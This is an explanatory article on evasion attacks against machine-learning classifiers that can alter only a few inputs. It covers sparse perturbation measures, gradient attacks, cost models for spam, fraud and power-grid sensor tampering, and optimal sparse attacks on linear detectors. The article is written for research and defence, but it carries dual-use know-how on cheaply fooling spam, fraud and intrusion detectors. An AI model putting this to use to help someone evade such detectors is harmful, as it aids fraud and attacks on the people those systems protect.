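# Evasion attacks that can change only a few inputs: cost models, sparse perturbations and restricted access

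## Background: evasion attacks and ways to measure a change

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model to cause a wrong output. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, or someone might put stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates evasion from poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the model's training.

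Much of the research on evasion concerns attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. In other settings, the attacker can change only a few inputs but can set them to any value. For example, an attacker may have broken into three sensors out of fifty, or may be able to falsify two fields on a form.

### Classifiers, scores and the margin

A classifier is a function. It takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), and returns one score for each class. For an image the numbers are colour values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a loan application they might be income, age and the number of existing debts. The model's answer is the class with the highest score. (Researchers call these raw scores logits.)

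Suppose a photograph of a cat receives a score of 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "truck". The model answers "cat", and it does so with 0.9 to spare. That gap is the margin:

margin(x) = score of the true class − highest score among the other classes

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of d numbers that are zero where the input is unchanged, and submits x + δ. The attack succeeds when the margin of x + δ is below zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses this test for attacks on a few pixels. The attacker can lower the true class's score or raise another class's score, and both work equally well.

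With only two classes, a single number can express the attacker's goal. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, use a function that is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, so the attacker tries to push its value below zero. They add that a sensible attacker would aim for a sample that the model misclassifies with high confidence, because the defender could catch one just below zero by shifting the threshold slightly.

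### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Any limit on the attacker requires a measure of how large the perturbation δ is. Four measures are in common use. The perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0), for a model with five inputs, illustrates how they differ.

- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, ignoring signs. Here it is 0.4.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them and take the root. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
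- L1 is the sum of the changes, again ignoring signs: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L0 is the number of inputs that changed at all. Here it is 2.

The first three are norms in the mathematical sense, so doubling δ doubles each of them. L0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling δ leaves it at 2. Replacing the 0.3 with 0.001 or 1,000 also leaves it at 2.

A dense attack may change every input, usually by a small amount, while a sparse attack may change only a few inputs, usually to any valid value. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 values in all. A common L∞ limit on this data is 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. The table compares a dense perturbation that changes every value by this full limit with a sparse one that turns a single black pixel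 white.

| Measure | Every colour value shifted by 8/255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.03 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 (colour values) | 3,072 | 3 |
| L0 (pixels) | 1,024 | 1 |

The single-pixel change and the faint overall shift are practically the same size in straight-line (L2) distance. But the single-pixel change is about 32 times over the limit in L∞, and the overall shift is as large as a perturbation can be in L0, since it changes every pixel. A defence's success against one is therefore weak evidence that it will work against the other.

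The last two rows also count changes in different units. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) treats each colour value as a separate input, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts pixels. A budget of 20 pixels allows changes to as many as 60 colour values, so results in the two units are not directly comparable.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, object to L0 because it gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one. They argue that nobody can see the tiny changes in an image, so a useful measure of sparsity should reflect how the total change is spread over the pixels. This is a good objection when the attacker needs to avoid notice, but not when the difficulty is gaining access to the input, since breaking into a sensor takes the same work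 however much the attacker changes its reading.

### Gradients and projected gradient descent

Most attacks on neural networks search for a perturbation with the help of gradients. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse; the margin with its sign reversed will do. The gradient of the loss is a list of d slopes, one per input, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that input rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the slopes in a loop:

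1. Compute the gradient at the current input.
2. Move every input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside the set of allowed perturbations, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
4. Repeat.

In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, step 2 keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every input by the same amount. Under an L∞ limit the projection is trivial: clip each input back to within the limit of its original value. (The method climbs the loss, and the word "descent" survives because climbing a function is the same as descending its negative.)

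A search of this kind could get stuck at a poor solution. To check whether this happens, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and compared the losses it reached. The end points lay far apart, but the losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other methods relying only on gradients would be unlikely to do much better.

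That evidence comes from L∞ limits, and two things change under a limit on L0. First, the allowed set is no longer convex, so the average of two allowed perturbations may be forbidden. If the attacker may change one input, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), changes two. Second, a slope describes only what happens near the current point, while a sparse attacker moves a pixel from one end of its range to the other. The task is then largely to choose which inputs to change. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from 1,024, and Cinà, Villani and colleagues note that finding the smallest L0 count is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

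### What the attacker can see of the model

PGD needs the model's parameters, or at least its gradients. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. Few real attackers know that much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary.

A query-only attack uses the model's answers to inputs that the attacker submits. If the answers include scores, the attacker can change an input slightly, see how the score changes and estimate the slope without computing a gradient. NIST calls these attacks score-based. If the answer is only a label, most queries reveal very little, because the label stays the same until the input crosses a boundary between classes. Label-only attacks, which NIST calls decision-based, therefore tend to search along that boundary. In both cases, the number of queries is a separate measure of the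 attacker's effort, and NIST says recent methods typically need under 1,000.

Biggio and colleagues model an attacker who knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier and attacks it, hoping that the same altered input will also fool the original.

What an attacker knows about a model is separate from which inputs they can change. Someone with a full copy of a plant's monitoring model may control only one sensor, while someone who knows nothing about a document filter may be free to rewrite the whole document.

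### Two forms of the attack problem

The attacker wants a small change to the input and a bad mistake from the model, but a smaller change makes a bad mistake harder to cause. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks by whether they fix the size of the change or the severity of the mistake.

The minimum-change form asks for the smallest perturbation that works:

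minimise the size of δ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

The fixed-budget form sets a limit and asks for the most damage within it:

maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to the size of δ being at most ε

In both problems, x + δ must also stay within the valid range of the data. Under L0, the budget is a whole number, usually written as k. The spammer described by Biggio and colleagues faces a fixed-budget problem, because the message loses its meaning if too many words change.

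The minimum-change form gives more information than the fixed-budget form. If the smallest perturbation that fools the model on a given image changes seven pixels, an attack on that image can succeed only with a budget of seven or more. The fixed-budget form gives a result for only one budget, but it suits an attacker whose limit is set by circumstances. Someone who controls five sensors gains nothing by leaving two of them alone, and may as well use all five to make the model's error as confident as possible.

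### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both with and without an attack, for a given measure and budget. For example, suppose a model is tested on five images. It misclassifies one without an attack, and the other four need at least 2, 3, 7 and 12 changed pixels before it fails. Its accuracy without an attack is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of two pixels, 40% at five and 20% at ten.

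In practice nobody knows those minimum numbers. An attack that fails may have missed a perturbation that exists, so, as *RobustBench* (2020) explains, a figure from running attacks is an upper bound on the true one. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, gives a lower bound. The upper bound can be far above the true figure. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained against sparse attacks. At a budget of 20 pixels, two versions of an established gradient-based attack left the model with a robust accuracy of 84.0% and 80.5%. The paper's new attack reduced it to 58.0% at the same budget, so running only the older attack would have overstated the model's robustness by more than 20 points.

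Measuring robustness at a single budget can also mislead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against budget size until accuracy reaches zero. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a series of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places depending on the budget.

The choice of measure matters even more, because a good score against dense attacks is no evidence of safety against an attacker who controls a few inputs completely. Of the twelve CIFAR-10 models in their study that were trained only against L∞ attacks, eleven kept between 51% and 68% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The five L∞-trained models in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* kept between 3.1% and 8.5% against 20 changed pixels, about 2% of the picture. Sparse training can also fail against dense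 attacks. Scionis and colleagues tested a model with the same kind of sparse training as the one that scored 58.0%, and its robust accuracy was 0.0% at 8/255 under L∞.

### Where a count is the natural limit

For photographs, L0 is one of several ways to measure a change. The one-pixel attack showed that changing a single pixel can fool some classifiers, but an attacker who can change one pixel of an image file can generally change them all. Attacks on photographs limit the number of changed pixels to keep the change inconspicuous or to probe the model.

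The situation is different when each input comes from its own source. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, describe a network in which a separate sensor measures each feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor controls that feature in every record, but no others. The effort goes into taking over the sensor, and a large change to its readings then takes about as much work as a small one. The same reasoning applies when an attacker must bribe a clerk to alter a record, or change a word in a document that must keep its meaning.

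The other reason to use a count is that, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, it suits tables whose columns differ in type and scale. L1 and L2 add the changes together, and there is no obvious way to add five degrees of temperature to two bars of pressure, let alone to a switch from "married" to "single". Analysts can rescale the columns first, but then L1 and L2 depend on the scaling they chose, while the number of changed columns stays the same.

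A plain count of changed inputs assumes that the inputs are independent and that they all matter equally. Biggio and colleagues observe that an attacker cannot simply remove content from a malicious PDF file, and that adding content may change several features at once. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) points out that features in a table, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable. For example, an expert reviewing a loan application will check the income more carefully than the minor fields. A forger might therefore prefer to change three minor fields rather than the income, although that is the larger attack by L0.

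## Cost models: what each change costs the attacker

A forger may prefer to falsify three minor fields rather than the income because the three changes cost less in total. A count of changed fields doesn't reflect this difference, but a cost function does. The function c(x, x′) gives the attacker's cost of changing the original input x into the altered input x′. The attacker's budget is then an amount of cost, such as $50, instead of a number of inputs.

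### From a plain count to shared prices

The L0 count is itself a cost function, in which every changed input costs one unit:

c(x, x′) = the number of inputs i where x′ᵢ differs from xᵢ

*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of attacks on an intrusion detector by counting changes, and notes that this count is not a sum of money.

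A weighted count gives each input its own price pᵢ:

c(x, x′) = the sum of pᵢ over the changed inputs

Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, suggest weighting features this way for spam, where the attacker adds or drops words. They would use domain knowledge to set the weights, giving a high weight to a feature that is hard to modify or that the attacker's profit depends on. The size of a change still doesn't affect its cost.

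Under a linear cost it does. Each input has a rate aᵢ, and the attacker pays the rate times the size of the change:

c(x, x′) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assigns a cost to every change from the message that makes the spammer's best sales pitch. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, a linear cost is a weighted count of the changed inputs.

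For continuous inputs, a linear cost might seem to favour many small changes, but the opposite can happen. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek show that the cheapest attack changes a single input, the one with the largest ratio of |wᵢ| to aᵢ. Suppose the attacker must lower the total by 6 and has two inputs to choose from, with weights 3 and 2 and rates 2 and 1. Using the first input takes a change of 2 and costs 4. Using the second takes a change of 3 and costs only 3, so the attacker should leave the more influential input alone. (This assumes that the input can move as far as the attacker needs.)

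A richer model has a separate price Wᵢ for each transition from one value of an input to another:

c(x, x′) = Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

This works for categories as well as numbers, and an increase can cost more than a decrease. An infinite price rules a transition out, as in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026). Prices can also follow a curve. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, model a loan applicant who pays people with excellent credit to share their accounts. They assume that each deal moves the applicant's credit score halfway to the maximum of 1, and they put the price of a deal at $10,000 for the sake of an example:

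c(x, x′) = $10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. A linear cost model would assign the first change five times the cost of the second.

Finally, several inputs can share one price. If a single break-in gives access to a whole group of inputs, the attacker pays the group's price P once, however many of its members they change:

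c(x, x′) = the sum of P over the groups with at least one changed input

*A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) describes a power grid in which an attacker had to corrupt seven measurements to falsify one reading of the power flow between two substations without detection. The seven measurements came from five substations. Because a substation usually collects all its measurements in one remote terminal unit, the attacker could corrupt all seven by breaking into five units.

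### The cheapest disguise for a spam message

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, used transition prices to work out the best strategy for a spammer. The spammer receives a payoff when a message gets past the filter and pays for the changes that get it there:

attacker's utility = payoff if the message passes − cost of the changes

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. Each value of an input has a score, the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds these scores to a constant that reflects the overall share of spam, and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The gap is the total minus the threshold. Changing an input lowers the total by some amount, which Dalvi and colleagues call the gain of the change.

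The spammer wants to close the gap as cheaply as possible. For each input i and each new value v, let z(i, v) be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 if not. The task is then an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers:

minimise Σ cost(i, v) × z(i, v)

subject to Σ gain(i, v) × z(i, v) ≥ gap, with at most one new value for each input

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum-cost camouflage. Its cost is the message's minimal evasion cost, the lowest cost of getting the message past this filter.

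Suppose the gap is 4 and three changes are available.

| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Change A closes the gap alone at a cost of 5. Changes B and C close it together at a total cost of 4. The lowest-cost attack therefore has an L0 count of two, twice that of the sparsest attack.

This is a form of the knapsack problem. In the usual version, someone packs items to get the highest total value within a weight limit. Here, value corresponds to progress toward closing the gap and weight to cost, and the spammer has to close the gap at the lowest total cost. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the camouflage problem is NP-hard because the knapsack problem can be translated into it. The difficulty comes from the unequal costs. If every change has a cost of one unit, the spammer can make the changes with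 the largest gains until the gap closes.

Dynamic programming solves the problem with unequal prices. The method first rounds the gains and the gap to whole steps. It then fills in a table of best(i, w), the lowest cost of closing a gap of w with only the first i inputs. When each input has one possible change, the rule is:

best(i, w) = the smaller of best(i − 1, w) and cost(i) + best(i − 1, w − gain(i))

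The first option leaves input i alone. The second changes it and closes the rest of the gap with the inputs before it. A gap of zero or less costs nothing to close. For the example, the table looks like this:

| Changes available | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom-right entry is the lower of two costs. Without C, the minimum cost is 5. With C, the cost is 4, which is 2 for C itself plus 2 to close the remaining gap of 2. Finer rounding gives a more exact answer but takes longer, because the running time grows with the number of steps in the gap.

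The spammer sends the disguised message only if its cost is below the payoff. At a payoff of 4.5, it is worth making changes B and C but not A. At a payoff of 3, no attack is worthwhile, and the spammer can tell without filling in the table. No change gains more than one unit per unit of cost, so spending 3 would gain at most 3 of the 4 units needed. Dalvi and colleagues use this test to skip messages that can't be disguised for less than the payoff.

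Other attackers might make more changes than they need to get past the filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, model one attacker with a strict cost budget and another who minimises the sum of the filter's score and the cost of the changes. The second attacker keeps making changes as long as each lowers the score by more than it costs, even after the message would pass.

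Dalvi and colleagues tested their spammer on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, with a payoff of 20 for each spam message that got through. They tried three sets of attack costs and two filters. One was ordinary naive Bayes. The other also estimated how likely each message was to be disguised spam, by working out which spam messages would have it as their lowest-cost disguise. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when a false alarm cost the defender ten times as much as a missed spam message.

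| What the spammer pays for | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes made | 94 | – |
| Added words, 1 unit each | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters, 0.1 units each | 477 | 94 |
| Words replaced by synonyms, 1 unit each | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message when the spammer could add about 20 words. Replacing words with synonyms helped the spammer less than adding words did against the ordinary filter, but more against the adapted one. The adapted filter had two advantages that a real one would lack: it knew the spammer's cost model exactly, and the spammer did not know that it had adapted. When the two sides took turns adapting in the added-words version, the filter's performance never settled. The filter came to treat the words spammers added as signs of spam, so spammers stopped using them, and the words then became useful for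 disguising spam again.

### What an attack costs and whether anyone would notice

Attacks on images usually have to be hard to see. Kireev and colleagues argue that this requirement is poorly defined for tabular data and often irrelevant. Their example is a fraud detector that uses a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether anyone would notice a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone. And a fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector has no reason to care how different it looks from $200. Kireev and colleagues therefore limit what the attacker spends, and otherwise require only that the altered record is a feasible example, meaning one that obeys the rules of the domain, such as having a positive amount.

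A more expensive change can be less noticeable. A stolen payment card costs money but may look ordinary in the data, while an odd email address is nearly free but an analyst might notice it. The attacker can still account for the risk of detection in money, by subtracting the expected loss from the payoff.

Dalvi and colleagues gave every spam message the same payoff, whereas Kireev and colleagues let the payoff vary from record to record. Kireev and colleagues compare an attacker who has the same cost budget for every record with one who attacks only if the profit, payoff minus cost, reaches a chosen minimum. If that minimum is $50, the second attacker can spend up to $150 on a $200 fraud and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one.

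The attack changes one feature at a time, picking the change that raises the model's score for the target class most per dollar. This greedy method can miss the cheapest attack. On the fraud data, the median attack cost the minimum, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum.

Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on data about Twitter bots, card fraud and home loans. In the fraud data, the attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. Changing both the device type and the email domain therefore costs $0.30, far less than changing the card type alone. The table shows the share of correctly classified records that the attack turned into errors, averaged over three types of model.

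| Limit on the attacker's cost | Card fraud | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower budget ($10 for fraud, $1,000 for bots) | 45.3% | 80.2% |
| Higher budget ($30 for fraud, $10,000 for bots) | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| No more than the payoff | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| None | 68.2% | 87.0% |

The attack could change the model's answer on 87% of the Twitter accounts when cost was ignored, but on only 22% without losing money. A robustness figure that ignores payoffs would therefore make this detector look much weaker than it is against an attacker seeking profit. However, the 22% depends on a rough assumption. The payoff was the account's number of followers, which in effect values each follower at a dollar. The home-loan results have a similar weakness, since average profits were between $400,000 and $600,000 because the payoff was the entire loan.

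Kireev and colleagues trained models on altered records as a defence, and compared them with models that simply blank out every feature the attacker can change. On the Twitter data, blanking lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a subtler defence had little accuracy to recover. The drop was larger on the other datasets, from 75.5% to 68.5% on fraud and from 68.0% to 55.6% on loans.

On those two datasets, the defense's success depended on which attacker the defender trained against. Training against a fixed cost budget did little to stop a profit-seeking attacker on the loan data, and with some settings it raised the attacker's profit. Training that protected high-payoff records more strongly worked against both kinds of attacker. When the attacker could also change the payoff, for example by raising the transaction amount, the trained models still did better than undefended ones,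 but stricter training no longer reliably reduced successful attacks.

Nwokoye and colleagues applied this kind of training to detectors that keep learning from network traffic, with a cost of one unit per change. Their results show how a weak search can make a cost budget meaningless. The accuracy of their most fragile trained model fell from 98.6% to 93.3% when the attacker could change a tenth of the features, and it stayed at 93.3% even when the attacker could change all of them. The search tried features one at a time and kept a change only if it caused an error, after which it had nothing left to improve. No attack therefore changed more than one feature, and a larger budget made no difference. Nwokoye and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited search and not to proven robustness.

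### Where the prices come from

Some of the prices in Kireev and colleagues' study come from darknet markets, including $20 for a payment card and $10 for a SIM card. Others are assumptions, such as $100 to transfer a car to someone else for the length of a loan application and $1,000 for a fake university diploma. The study's profit figures in dollars are only as reliable as these assumptions.

When Kireev and colleagues trained a model against a budget of $10 and attacked it with a budget of $1,000, the attacker made a large profit. They argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. They are right if the model gives the same answer for every change within the budget, because higher costs only reduce the number of changes the attacker can afford. But training against a larger budget can reduce accuracy. On the fraud data, training against a budget of $30 reduced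 it so much that blanking out the three changeable features was the better choice.

A lower bound on the cost of changes is not enough when honest people also adjust their data. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies decisions such as loan approvals, where everyone wants a yes whether or not they qualify. Suppose qualified applicants start with a score of 8 and unqualified ones with 7, and the lender expects that anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points. A pass mark of 9.5 then separates the groups perfectly. But the lender rejects everyone if applicants can raise their scores by only 1 point, and accepts everyone if they can raise them by 3.

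Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that even a small error in the assumed cost function can make a seemingly perfect classifier wrong half the time. Their result covers linear classifiers and costs based on a norm, such as L1 or L2 with a separate weight for each input. If the assumed and true weights differ at all, there is a population on which the classifier is perfect under the assumed cost but has this error rate under the true one. They recommend choosing the classifier with the best worst-case performance over a range of plausible costs.

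That proof uses a population constructed to make the error as harmful as possible, so the error may do less harm on ordinary data. Li and Vorobeychik tested a defence that repeatedly adds successful attacks to the training data, and found that it still worked well under several kinds of mismatch between the assumed attacker and the real one.

### When separate prices do not add up

All these cost functions except the group price add up a separate price for each input. Kireev and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and it can overstate the attacker's cost when one input can replace another. If a spammer changes "money" to "cash", a plain count gives a cost of 2 because one word is removed and another is added, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' synonym prices give a cost of 1.

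In an earlier paper, Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, proposed a cost function that makes it 0. They put each input i in a group Fᵢ with its substitutes, such as synonyms or misspellings, and compare the original value of i with the new values of the changed inputs in that group:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ × (the smallest |x′ⱼ − xᵢ| over the changed inputs j in Fᵢ)

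The swap has no cost because the message still contains a word from the same group. In simulated attacks on emails from the company Enron, this cost function gave much lower attack costs than the linear one, and the difference grew with the size of the groups. A defender who assigns each word a separate cost would therefore conclude too often that an attack exceeds the spammer's budget. Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is to merge each group into a single input, so that swapping words within a group leaves the filter's inputs unchanged.

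Pricing each change separately can also underestimate the total cost, because one change may require others. A forger who raises the income on a loan application might also need a matching payslip and bank statement. Kireev and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out features that depend on one another. Both errors occur in the power-grid example. At one unit per reading, falsifying the target reading seems to cost 1. Avoiding detection raises the cost to 7, and the shared terminal units lower it to 5.

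## How a limit on the number or choice of inputs changes the best attack

An attacker who can move every input slightly should usually move all of them, but one who can change only two inputs should choose them carefully and move them as far as possible. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where each input affects the score independently of the others.

### The best attack on a linear classifier

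Suppose a detector flags an input when its score is above zero, and computes the score from weights wᵢ and a constant b:

score(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

Adding δᵢ to input i changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. To lower the score, the attacker decreases inputs with positive weights and increases inputs with negative weights.

Under an L∞ limit of ε, every one of these moves helps, so the best dense attack moves each input by the full ε. It lowers the score by:

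ε × Σ|wᵢ|

A sparse attacker may change only k inputs but can move each one to the end of its range. Let rᵢ be how far input i can move in the direction that lowers the score. Moving it that far lowers the score by |wᵢ|rᵢ. The best sparse attack changes the k inputs with the largest |wᵢ|rᵢ, because swapping any of them for another input can't lower the score further.

For example, suppose a detector has ten inputs and a current score of 2.4. One heavy input has a weight of 4, one medium input has a weight of 2, and eight light inputs have a weight of 1 each. The weights add up to 14, so the dense attack needs an ε of about 0.171 (2.4/14). Each input can move by up to 0.5, so the sparse attacker can lower the score by 2 with the heavy input, by 1 with the medium input and by 0.5 with each light input. The heavy input alone is not enough, but the heavy and medium inputs together lower the score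 by 3, so the sparse attack changes two inputs.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives formulas for the best attack on a linear function under L∞, L2 and L1 limits. Gradient attacks on neural networks use these formulas to choose each step. The table applies them and the L0 rule to the example.

| Limit | Best attack | Size needed | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Move every input by 0.171 | 0.171 | 10 |
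| L2 | Move each input in proportion to its weight | 0.454 | 10 |
| L1 | Move the heavy input by 0.5 and the medium input by 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| L0 | Move the heavy and medium inputs by 0.5 each | 2 inputs | 2 |

The L1 and L0 attacks use the same two inputs here, but they rank inputs differently. An L1 attacker has a limit on the total distance moved, so it starts with the input that has the largest weight. An L0 attacker has a limit on the number of inputs changed, so it also considers how far each input can move. If the heavy input could move by only 0.1, changing it would lower the score by 0.4, less than changing a light input would. The L0 attacker would then no longer start with the heavy input, although the L1 attacker still would.

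How unevenly the weights are spread affects the sparse attack but not the dense attack, which depends only on their sum. If all ten inputs had a weight of 1.4, the sum would still be 14 and the dense attack would still need 0.171, but the sparse attack would need to change four inputs instead of two. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a measure of this spread called weight evenness, which is 0 when one input has all the weight and 1 when all weights are equal. The original example scores 0.73.

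Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing inputs from a model can make it easier to evade. A spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary mail, yet the spammer may need to change fewer words. The researchers propose choosing inputs partly by accuracy and partly by the average number of changes an attacker would need.

### Why changing one input can be cheapest

Under a linear cost, the cheapest attack on a linear classifier changes only one input, as Lowd and Meek showed. To see why, let gᵢ be the drop in the score that comes from input i, which equals |wᵢδᵢ|. The attacker pays aᵢ|δᵢ| for it, where aᵢ is the input's rate. This can also be written as:

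cost of input i = gᵢ × aᵢ / |wᵢ|

Each input therefore has a fixed cost per unit of score, aᵢ/|wᵢ|. Lowering the score by G costs at least G times the smallest of these ratios, and changing only the input with that ratio achieves this minimum. The ratio stays the same however far the input moves, so the attacker never has a reason to switch to another one.

The argument fails when inputs have limited ranges. At a rate of 1 for every input, the heavy input in the example has the lowest cost per unit of score, 0.25. It would have to move by 0.6 to lower the score enough by itself, but it can move by only 0.5. The attacker moves it that far, which lowers the score by 2, and then moves the medium input to lower the score by the remaining 0.4. The total cost rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

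Biggio and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked a linear detector of malicious PDF files whose features were keyword counts, each capped at 100. Their attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached the cap, then moved to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the detector, so many of these attacks probably changed only one feature.

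Changing the lowest-cost inputs one at a time, each as far as allowed, is still optimal as long as the attacker can change the last one only partway. On/off inputs can't be changed partway, so if their costs differ, the attacker again has to solve a knapsack problem.

### Searching for inputs in a non-linear model

In a neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. Suppose a score equals 0.5 − x₁x₂ and both inputs start at 0. The score's slope with respect to each input is zero, and changing either input alone leaves the score at 0.5, but changing both to 1 lowers it to −0.5. An attacker who tests inputs one at a time would miss this attack.

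Testing every combination of pixels quickly becomes impossible as the number an attacker can change increases. A computer can check all 523,776 pairs of pixels in a 1,024-pixel image. But at a billion sets per second, checking every set of 20 pixels would take more than 10²⁵ years, and the attacker would also have to find the best colours for each set.

Gradient attacks avoid this search by improving a single perturbation step by step, but under an L0 limit they can get stuck with a poor choice of inputs because the set of allowed perturbations is not convex. After each step, the projection keeps the k largest changes and resets the others to zero. Suppose k is 2 and the attack has moved two pixels by 0.3 each. A third pixel would do more damage, but its first step is only 0.05, so the projection cancels it, and the same happens at every later step. To switch pixels, the attack would first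 have to undo a change that is already helping.

### Why an L1 limit does not guarantee few changes

An L1 limit may not avoid this problem for images. Its set of allowed perturbations is convex, and on a linear function without range limits, the best L1 attack spends its whole budget on one input. But no colour value in an image can change by more than 1, and most have less room than that, so the attack may have to spread its budget over several inputs.

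Croce and Hein worked out the best step when colour values must stay within their allowed range. The attacker sorts the values by the steepness of the slope, moves the steepest to the end of its range and continues down the list until the L1 budget runs out. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average, so an L1 budget of ε changes about 2ε values. For a budget of 12, which is common on CIFAR-10, the expected number is about 25.

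That is under 1% of the 3,072 colour values in the image, but it applies only to a single step. Croce and Hein found that such sparse steps would make slow progress, so their attack starts by changing a fifth of the values at once and changes fewer in later steps. An L1 limit also allows perturbations that are not sparse. For example, a budget of 12 can shift every colour value by almost one brightness level out of 255. Duhme and colleagues point out that Croce and Hein designed their attack to be sparse but did not check the result with an independent measure.

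Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks need large changes to individual colour values. They capped the change to each value, kept the L1 budget the same and let the attacks spread their changes more widely. To measure the spread, they used effective support:

effective support = (Σ|δᵢ|)² / Σδᵢ²

If n inputs all change by the same amount, the effective support is n. The effective support never exceeds the L0 count. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success, while the median effective support nearly tripled.

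Without a cap on how many inputs they could change, the attacks already spread their changes fairly widely. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of at most 4, the median effective support was 37. A typical successful perturbation therefore changed at least 37 colour values, although Croce and Hein's calculation gives about nine for a single step at that budget. So a small L1 distance is poor evidence that an attacker could succeed with access to only a few inputs.

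Large changes mattered more against some models trained to resist attacks. On two models trained against L∞ attacks, Croce and Hein's attack kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. This is to be expected, because a tight cap makes an L1 attack more like the L∞ attacks used to train these models.

### Planning for the limit from the start

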